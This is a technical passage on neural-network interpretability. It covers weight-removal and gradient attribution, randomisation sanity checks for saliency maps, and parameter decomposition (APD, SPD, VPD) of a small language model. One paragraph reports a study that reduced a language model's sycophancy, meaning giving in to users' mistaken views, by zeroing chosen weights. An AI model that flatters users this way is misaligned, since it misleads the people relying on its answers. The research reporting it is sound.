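ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so removing each one in turn takes about 25 million forward passes per image, while calculating the derivatives takes as much computation as three forward passes. Removing whole filters is more practical, at about 25,000 passes. Standardising the derivatives adds a forward and a backward pass for every validation image, but only once per network. Testing rules takes the most computation per weight. With 100 candidate rules, a single weight can require 201 runs over the text sample, one without the weight and two for each rule. The researchers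 therefore tested only a sample of the weights.

The advantage of derivatives shrinks when the explanation concerns many outputs, because each backward pass differentiates a single number. To reduce the number of passes, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, multiplied each output by 1 or −1 at random, added the results and squared the derivative of the sum. On average the cross terms cancel, leaving the sum of the outputs' squared derivatives. Four rounds of random signs per batch were enough to find groups of weights specialised for particular tasks, in a pattern consistent with the one they had found by removing each weight individually.

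### When the derivative misjudges a removal

Let $g$ and $h$ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to a weight $w$. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-w$, so a second-order Taylor expansion, which *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives for a single weight, predicts

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -wg + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2h.$$

Parameter saliency uses $|g|$ and leaves out $w$. A weight close to zero can have a large derivative, but removing it hardly changes anything. Parameter saliency therefore predicts the effect of a small adjustment, as in the fine-tuning test, more directly than the effect of a removal. The quantities $|g|$ and $-wg$ differ in the same way as a saliency map and gradient times input.

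The estimate $-wg$ fails when the curvature term is large. Suppose $w = 1$, $g = 0.2$ and $h = 1$. The first term is −0.2, which suggests that removing the weight would reduce the loss. But the second term is 0.5, so the loss rises by 0.3. The best value of this weight is 0.8, so lowering it slightly reduces the loss, but setting it to zero goes far past that.

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error from deleting it. Measuring this weight by weight would be "prohibitively laborious", so they estimated it. At a minimum of the training error, $g$ is zero for every weight and the first term disappears, so they ranked weights by $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2h$. Computing these second derivatives took about as much work as computing the gradient. In a digit classifier with 2,578 adjustable weights, the sum of the scores predicted the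 rise in error well until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. After that, higher-order terms and interactions between the deleted weights became too important to ignore.

The KL divergence has the same property for every network, trained or not. It is zero when the weight does not change and can never be negative, so its first derivative there is zero. The leading term for removing a weight is

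$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{w^2}{2}\sum_t p(t)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial w}\right)^2.$$

Gradients can still estimate the divergence, but the estimate has to average their squares over the possible tokens.

Curvature does not help when a removal switches a unit on or off. Take the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ at $(0.2, 1)$, where the output is 1.6 and the second unit is off. Its six weights give:

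| Weight | Value | Derivative of the output | Predicted change, $-wg$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to unit 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| $x_2$ to unit 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unit 1 to output | 1 | 1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| $x_1$ to unit 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ to unit 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Unit 2 to output | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five predictions are exact, because the output of a ReLU network changes linearly with any one weight until a unit switches on or off. The exception is the weight that keeps the second unit off. Removing that weight raises the unit's input to 0.6, which turns the unit on and lowers the output by 0.6. The first and second derivatives with respect to this weight are both zero, so neither the first-order nor the second-order term captures the change.

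In practice, derivatives often rank removals well by their effect. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov et al. (2019) scored filters by squared products of weight and derivative. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, these scores had a rank correlation above 93% with a reliable estimate of each filter's true importance. But they averaged over many images, and errors that cancel in an average could still matter for a single output.

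For the largest networks, researchers can use derivatives to choose which weights to remove, then remove them to check the choice. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, averaged $-wg$ over 512 examples in which a language model had given in to a user's mistaken view. Testing every weight by removal on the same examples would have taken over a trillion forward passes. They used the averages to choose 1,000 of the model's billions of weights, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the chosen weights to zero. When they ran the altered model, it gave in less often, including on new questions and phrasings, and its general abilities stayed close to the original's. But it was also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

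## Randomising the weights to test an explanation method

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys everything the network learned in training. A heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't have shown what the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test of explanation methods, and some widely used ones failed. Later work found that a larger change in the map doesn't necessarily mean the method is better, so the test can reject methods but is a poor way to rank those that pass.

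### The two tests

The main test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a copy with new random weights. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialise the output layer first, then the layer below it, and so on down to the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In the independent version, they re-initialise one layer at a time and leave the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

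They compare the maps using several measures. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels, using either the signed scores or their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average value, contrast and pattern of small patches, and another measure compares the directions of edges. When they compared the saliency maps of 50 images with random noise, all these measures were within 0.002 of zero.

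In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it fits more than 95% of them. This network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a normally trained network, the method does not depend on the relationship between images and labels. Unlike the first test, which only replaces weights with random numbers, this one requires training another network.

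| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Map after randomising the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Changes | Changes |
| SmoothGrad | Changes more than guided backpropagation | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, IG | Looks similar, but the signs change | Still shows the digit, but the signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

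Guided backpropagation failed the test. It computes a derivative in the usual way, but also sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. For a bone X-ray, its maps for a trained network and for one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network at all. Adebayo and colleagues explain how a network can produce edges without training. Take a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ that slides over the image, followed by ReLU units whose outputs add up to the score $l$. The derivative at a pixel is

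$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\,w_{pq},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. In a uniform area, all nine nearby units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge, some units are on and others are off, which gives a different value. The outline of an object can therefore appear even when the filter's weights are random.

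### Why an IG map can keep the shape of the image

With a black baseline, IG multiplies the average derivative by the image itself. Suppose the derivatives are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the image has bright areas of value 1 and dark areas of value 0.1. Averaged over patches of 10 by 10 pixels, the absolute scores are about ten times as large in the bright areas as in the dark ones, and they vary randomly by only about 8% between patches of equal brightness. A viewer who sees absolute values will therefore recognise the picture, even though the derivatives contain no information. The signs are random, however, so the signed scores of two such maps are uncorrelated.

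Adebayo and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs by multiplying each one by two unrelated random vectors. The photograph dominated both products, even when the vectors differed drastically.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had drawn a broader conclusion in their first report, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They found that methods including the plain gradient gave surprisingly similar maps for random and trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent IG, defended it in *A Note about*. They attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted pixels that always score zero.

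Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black. With a black baseline, IG gives them a score of zero whatever the weights are. If a share $z$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and the absolute scores of the others are unrelated, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 for $z = 0.5$ and 0.98 for $z = 0.8$, so unrelated networks can appear to have almost identical explanations. Sundararajan and Taly averaged the results for 50 digits:

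| Comparison of IG maps | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, nonzero pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The 0.4 also comes from the image. When they multiplied the digits by random vectors, the nonzero pixels had a correlation of 0.424.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came out after this exchange and confirmed that the signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. By then the two sides agreed on the numbers but still disagreed about how to display them. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They add that the IG scores sum to nearly zero in a randomised network, which users can't see if the software rescales every map to the same range. Adebayo and colleagues reply that people look at the picture, and that an analyst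 could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation. Both points can be right, because the signed IG scores pass the test but the usual picture of their absolute values does not.

### The choice of task

A map may also stay the same because the trained and random networks respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network's map highlights the digit, it will resemble the correct map for the trained network, even if the method works perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs also contain one centred object.

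The task determines both the images and what the trained network learns, so it can distort the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(t \mid x)\,\bigl[S(x, M_t) - S(x, M')\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. They then designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso counted for the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for the random network. Training a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing also changed the guided backpropagation maps.

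These examples show that guided backpropagation does depend on what a network has learned. The earlier failure still matters, because if a photograph contains one obvious object, a user can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both pass once the task is suitable.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed saliency maps more for text than for images.

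### Why some structure survives from the top down

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two conflicting results about guided backpropagation. It does badly in tests that randomise the network's weights. But when they replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred ones, guided backpropagation predicted the drop in the output much better than the gradient, gradient times input or IG.

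Part of the answer lies in SSIM, which rewards noise. One of its factors for a pair of patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero. If each variance is 0.05 and $C$ is 0.001, the factor is only 0.01. A noisy map therefore appears to change completely when the weights do, and gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Their good scores may reflect this noise as well as their dependence on the weights.

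Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The partly randomised network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ can't respond to it either, so a faithful method should give the pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, uniform areas in photographs, such as a lake or grass, remained irrelevant.

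Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Binder and colleagues show that the ratio between the contributions of two groups of channels follows a Cauchy distribution when the next layer has random Gaussian weights. If the groups are the same size and one has activations ten times as large, its contribution is larger in absolute value about 94% of the time. Heatmaps will therefore often highlight the same areas before and after randomisation.

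In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry activations past some layers unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should therefore stay similar too, and a method could score better on the test only by adding noise or leaving out the unchanged part. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to detect whether randomisation affects a map at all.

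*GeoXplain* (2026) reports results that fit this account. It tested explanations of Aurora, a weather forecasting model, by randomising the weights progressively from the output back to the input. The maps gradually became less similar to the originals, but for every method the resemblance disappeared completely only after randomisation reached the encoder and the first processing of the input.

Preserved activations don't justify every failure of the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 left the maps from SplitLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Two other methods' maps changed strongly on the same networks. The last layers determine how the network combines its features into a score for each class, so a map that doesn't depend on them probably does little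 to explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two replacements. One of these, the "smooth" test, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input, then compares the averaged maps from before and after randomisation. This removes much of the noise that improves a method's score under SSIM, but requires 50 times as many explanations. Averaging made the gradient methods' maps from before and after randomisation considerably more similar, but barely changed the score of guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of the gap.

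The "efficient" test needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a completely random one. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b\log p_b, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$, $e$ is the original map, and $\hat e$ is the random network's map. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a positive $q$ is better. For example, if 90% of the original scores fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomisation makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.693 and $q$ is 1.13.

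This avoids SSIM, but the entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image. If randomisation moved a highlighted area from the dog to the grass without changing the scores themselves, $q$ would be zero, although the explanation would have changed completely.

The two tests also rank methods differently. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the efficient test, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random scores should rank last, but in some settings they ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, though by small margins.

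Hedström and colleagues then scored each test from 0 to 1 on how reliably it reacts to small and large disturbances. The average scores over 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods were 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.65 for the efficient one. A revised test scored highest in every combination, but often by less than the variation between runs. The explanations from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version.

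*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a control to the original test. It randomises all the weights of a graph-based weather model with five different seeds, then compares the random models' IG maps with each other and with the trained model's maps. The random models share the input and architecture but have learned nothing, so the similarity between their maps indicates how much resemblance to expect from input and architecture alone. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to each other. The trained weights therefore affect the IG maps, and this result does not depend on an arbitrary similarity threshold.

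### Random weights and gradient-free methods

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP depend on the weights only through the network's outputs, so with the same masks they give the same scores to any two networks that produce the same outputs. They have no backward rule like guided backpropagation's, which can discard the effect of the weights. If randomising the weights changes how the output responds to the masks, their scores have to change too.

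In one extreme case in *Playing the Network Backward*, randomising all the layers of a ResNet-50 made its output independent of which superpixels LIME and KernelSHAP removed. Their maps became constant, which is the correct explanation for a network whose output doesn't depend on its input. Rank correlation is undefined for a constant map, so the similarity was counted as zero by convention.

RISE can look much worse in this test because its scores include the average output. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which explains a vision transformer for medical images, the RISE maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of nearly 1, but the ranking of the patches changed, including which ones scored highest. IG changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

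The three-input saturated network shows how this can happen. RISE gives its inputs scores of 1, 1 and 0.75. If randomisation made the output 0.5 for every mask, the scores would all be 0.5. The cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.992, even though the randomised network ignores its inputs. Subtracting each map's average score first would reveal the difference, because the second map would then be zero everywhere. Occlusion scores are already differences between outputs, so they are all zero when the output is constant.

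Sampling also complicates the test. When the output is constant, a RISE map is an average of the random masks. With 8,000 masks, the scores of the grid cells typically vary by about 1%, and this chance pattern determines their ranking. Using the same masks for both networks would put the same pattern into both maps and make them look more alike, while fresh masks could make even two maps of the same trained network look different. A fair test therefore needs a second run on the trained network for comparison. LIME has a similar problem with SSIM, since both of its maps have the same superpixel borders whatever the scores inside them.

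Other methods that mask the input have also passed this test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) found that learned masks became less similar to the originals as the cascade randomised more layers. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), randomising the weights of a small network trained on synthetic images completely degraded all the maps, including those from a method based on Shapley values.

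### What a pass or a failure establishes

Sarpong and Commey call these tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing is necessary only if randomisation changes how the network responds to the input. For example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections rearranges the weights without changing the function, so a faithful map of the input should stay exactly the same. A failure is convincing evidence against a method when the network's behaviour has clearly changed but the map has not, preferably on a task where the original and randomised networks should rely on different parts of the image.

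Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and returned the noise as a heatmap would pass, with a similarity near zero. The connection weights method would also pass, because its products change when the weights do, even though it gives every image the same heatmap.

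## Splitting a network's weights into parts: parameter decomposition

Randomising the weights shows whether an explanation depends on them, but not what the weights do. Parameter decomposition is meant to show this by writing the weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The decomposition covers the whole network, and for each input it identifies the parts of the weights that the output depends on, whereas a saliency map scores the pixels or words of one input.

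One group of researchers, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, developed three parameter decomposition methods between January 2025 and spring 2026. All three use gradients in training, but only the first also uses them to determine which parts matter.

| Method | What a part is | How it measures importance | Which removals it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (APD) | A full set of weights for the whole network | Gradient attribution | All but the top parts at once |
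| Stochastic (SPD) | A simple piece of one weight matrix | A learned value from 0 to 1 | Random partial removals |
| Adversarial (VPD) | A simple piece of one weight matrix | A learned value from 0 to 1 | Random removals and the most damaging ones it can find |

### What counts as a part

The earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$ has four input weights, which form a matrix with one row per hidden unit. One way to split it is

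$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\ 3 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part carries $x_1$ to both hidden units, and the second carries $x_2$. At the input $(0, 1)$ the first part has no effect, so the network needs only the second. At $(1, 1)$ it needs both, because the output is 2 with both parts, 1 without the first and 0 without the second.

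There are endless other ways to split the same matrix, for example into its four separate weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes three criteria for choosing among them, based on the idea that the best description of a network is the shortest one. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few parts as possible to process each input, and each part should be simple.

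### APD: ranking the parts by gradient

In APD, each part $P_c$ contains a number for every weight in the network. To estimate how much a part matters for an input, the method multiplies each of these numbers by the derivative with respect to that weight. For a network with one output, the score is

$$A_c(x) = \left|\sum_i P_{c,i}\,\frac{\partial f(x, W)}{\partial W_i}\right|,$$

which is gradient times input with the part in place of the input. APD then keeps the highest-scoring parts, runs the network on their sum alone, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. Two further terms in the training loss keep the sum of all the parts close to the original weights and penalise complicated parts.

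Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct parts they could work out in advance. One network compressed 40 inputs into 10 hidden dimensions, and its correct parts were the 40 columns of its weight matrix. The parts APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, but were about 6% too short. Another network used 50 hidden units to compute 100 functions, so each unit had to contribute to several. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also contained a piece of a second function.

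The method is hard to use on larger networks. If the number of parts grows with the number of weights $N$, memory grows as $N^2$. The user also has to choose how many parts to keep, and a poor choice makes the right ones difficult to find.

### Why the researchers dropped gradient attribution

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists these two problems and adds a third, that gradient attributions often estimate a part's contribution poorly. It also mentions that some attribution methods fail basic sanity checks, though the plain gradient passed the weight randomisation test.

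The two-part split above shows how the estimate can fail. At $(1, 1)$ both hidden units are on, so slightly reducing the first part lowers both by the same amount and leaves the output at 2. The first part's gradient attribution is therefore 0, while the second part's is 2. If APD keeps only the higher-scoring part, the output is 1 instead of 2.

Integrated Gradients, which Braun and colleagues had suggested as a possible remedy for unreliable gradients, wouldn't help here. Scaling all the weights up from zero keeps both units on along the whole path, so the derivatives never change and the first part still scores 0. They had also suggested learning a mask for the parts during training, and SPD does something similar.

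### SPD: learning how much of each part can go

SPD first makes the parts much smaller. Each one belongs to a single weight matrix and is the product of a column $U_c$ and a row $V_c^\top$, as in the example:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top.$$

Such a product is a rank-one matrix, which reads one pattern from the incoming activations and writes one pattern to the output. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, a rank-one part takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations that share the same units.

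SPD then defines importance by removal. A small network, trained along with the parts, predicts an importance value $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each part. The value limits how far the method may reduce the part:

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \bigl(1 - g_c(x)\bigr)r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top.$$

The mask $m_c$ can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, so a part with importance 1 has to stay as it is, while a part with importance 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed. The output should remain the same for every permitted combination of masks. At $(1, 1)$ in the example, the output stays at 2 as long as at least a third of the first part remains, so the lowest valid importance values are 1/3 for the first part and 1 for the second. This also explains why the gradient is misleading, because shrinking the first part slightly doesn't change the output, but shrinking it by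 more than two thirds does.

Checking every combination is impossible, so SPD draws each $r_c$ at random. Its loss has four terms. One penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts. Two penalise changes in the output, with masks on all the weight matrices at once or on one matrix at a time. The fourth is

$$\sum_c g_c(x)^p,$$

which pushes the importance values down. Without it, the predictor could give every part an importance of 1 and never have to remove anything. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD found the correct parts in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones that APD could not manage.

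*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. It also describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, a method from another group that stays closer to gradients. This method looks for directions in the weights that can reconstruct the gradients of individual examples, rather than the weights themselves.

### Two parts that cancel

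It is not enough to use a simpler test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together and checks the output once. If we split the example matrix into its four separate weights and take the input $(1, 0)$, each hidden unit has a value of 3, and the output is $3 - 3 = 0$. With masks $a$ and $b$ on the two weights from $x_1$, the output is $3a - 3b$.

Removing both weights leaves the output at 0, so both would count as unimportant under the simpler test. But removing only one changes the output to 3 or −3. SPD detects this because its random masks usually scale the two weights by different amounts, which typically shifts the output by about 1.2. Both weights must therefore have an importance of 1. If a single part contains both weights, one mask applies to both, and the output is $3m - 3m = 0$ for any value of $m$. The requirement therefore favours the split by input over the split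 into separate weights, because the split by input leaves no part important at $(1, 0)$.

It also handles redundancy. In the saturated network, the output stays at 1 as long as the masks on the two weights add up to at least 1, so the weights' importance values must also add up to at least 1. By contrast, taking the derivative or removing one weight at a time gave both weights a score of 0.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show that a decomposition can fail badly without this requirement. Their example amounts to a lookup table, which a network with a single weight can illustrate. Let $f = wx$ with $w = 1$, and suppose there are 1,000 training inputs. Give each input its own part with a value of 1, and add one more part of −999 so that the parts sum to $w$. Every input now needs only its own part to get the correct output, but the parts don't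 explain how the network works. Keeping the parts for two inputs at once doubles the output.

If the parts that one input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, then keeping the ones that another input needs can't disturb the network's output on the first. The network should therefore still work on both inputs with all the parts that either one needs, so explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of many.

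### VPD: looking for the most damaging removal

Random masks can miss large errors when the effects of many small parts cancel. Suppose 50 parts each raise an output by 0.1, 50 others each lower it by 0.1, and all have an importance of 0. Random masks typically move the output by only about 0.3 because the errors mostly cancel, but removing just the parts that lower it raises it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without searching for such cases, a later search found masks that made the model worse than random guessing.

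VPD therefore uses a second optimiser, the adversary, which changes the values of $r_c$ to make the output as wrong as possible. The adversary follows the gradient of the error with respect to the masks, so VPD still uses gradients, but as a way to search for masks. The adversary can't change the mask of a part with importance 1. To keep the error low under the adversary's masks, VPD has to raise the importance of parts that matter or find better parts.

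The full loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the masks the adversary finds | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of $g_c^p$ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Parts that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the parts | 10,000,000 |

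The first two terms measure the change with the KL divergence, as in the tests of single weights. Whatever the parts leave out of the original weights counts as an extra part with an importance of 0, so the adversary can remove it too.

During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which changes how the importance term treats redundant parts. For the two weights of the saturated network at $p = 2$, the penalty is 0.5 if both importance values are 0.5 and 1 if they are 1 and 0, so the term favours equal values. At $p = 0.4$ the penalties are about 1.5 and 1, so the term favours keeping one weight and dropping the other.

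The frequency term breaks up parts that do two unrelated jobs. If $s_c$ is the sum of $g_c^p$ over all the tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $s_c\log_2(1 + s_c)$. A part that is fully important on 500 tokens contributes 4,484. Two parts that are each fully important on 250 tokens contribute 3,986 in total, so splitting lowers this penalty. The importance term is 500 either way.

### A language model in 38,912 parts

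Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations, and divided the other 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these parts were in use after training. At each token position, an average of 205 parts had an importance above 0, which is 2.1% of the parts in use.

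They then measured the model's loss in predicting the next token. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts in the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
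| Each part multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the parts reproduce the original almost perfectly. With only the 205 or so important parts at each position, the model still produces similar text, but its loss matches that of a model about an eighth of the way through training. Loss falls only slightly late in training, so the last column makes the gap look larger than the losses do.

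The decomposition does much worse against the adversary. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so some ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

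Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Two parts in the same layer make the model attend to recent tokens. One is in the query matrix and the other in the key matrix, which together determine where the model attends. Their weights are spread over several attention heads, which earlier methods usually mask as a whole. Removing the one in the query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part had little effect.

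Bushnaq and colleagues also tested their reading of a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They edited it to make the model continue with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, which supports their reading. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their method. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, found that training improved when it was limited to the one part whose description mentioned only German.

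### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative methods decompose activations. A transcoder replaces an MLP block with a much wider layer that has few active units on any one token and is trained to reproduce the block's output. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks of their model and compared how much each method raised the loss for a given number of active transcoder units or VPD parts. VPD raised the loss less under three different ways of counting.

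Part of that lead came from the training objective. VPD learns to match the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to match each block's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations instead received the output of earlier transcoders, the loss increased by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on the output of earlier transcoders failed when given the original activations. With VPD, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings. This is probably because the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors, which a subset of the original weights is less able to do.

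VPD also avoids splitting one part into many narrower ones as capacity grows. When the number of available parts increased eightfold, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of active transcoder units grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

### Gradients return in the circuit graphs

A list of important parts doesn't show how they work together. For that, Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs in which the nodes are parts and each edge measures the direct effect of one part on another. If $a_c = V_c^\top h$ is the activity of part $c$, where $h$ is the input to its matrix, the edge from part $b$ to part $c$ is

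$$\text{edge}(b \to c) = \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_b}\,a_b\,g_b.$$

The calculation blocks the derivative from passing through any other part, so only the direct effect counts. Removal determines the nodes, but each edge is gradient times input, multiplied by the importance of its source. The edges therefore have the same weakness that led the researchers to drop gradient attribution as a measure of importance. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that an edge's value can be far too small if the edge passes through a saturated attention head.

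To keep the graphs manageable, they learn new importance values for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the parts behind this prediction in two ways:

| How they chose the parts | Parts | Probability of "her" with the importance values as masks | Probability under the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| With random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
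| With the importance values as the only masks | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six parts form two clear paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other uses the verb to predict a pronoun. On their own, the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But they leave out the parts that suppress other continuations, and the adversary needed only four search steps to find a combination of partial removals among the other parts that destroys the prediction.

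Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem affects most methods that find circuits by masking without an adversary. These would include the masks learned over attention heads and MLP blocks, some of which also beat the full model at its own task. How serious the problem is depends on the claim. Six parts may be enough to predict "her", but they don't adequately describe everything the model does to predict it. Even the graph of 150 parts is incomplete, since the adversary lowers the probability to 0.443.

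### Scale, common mechanisms and robustness

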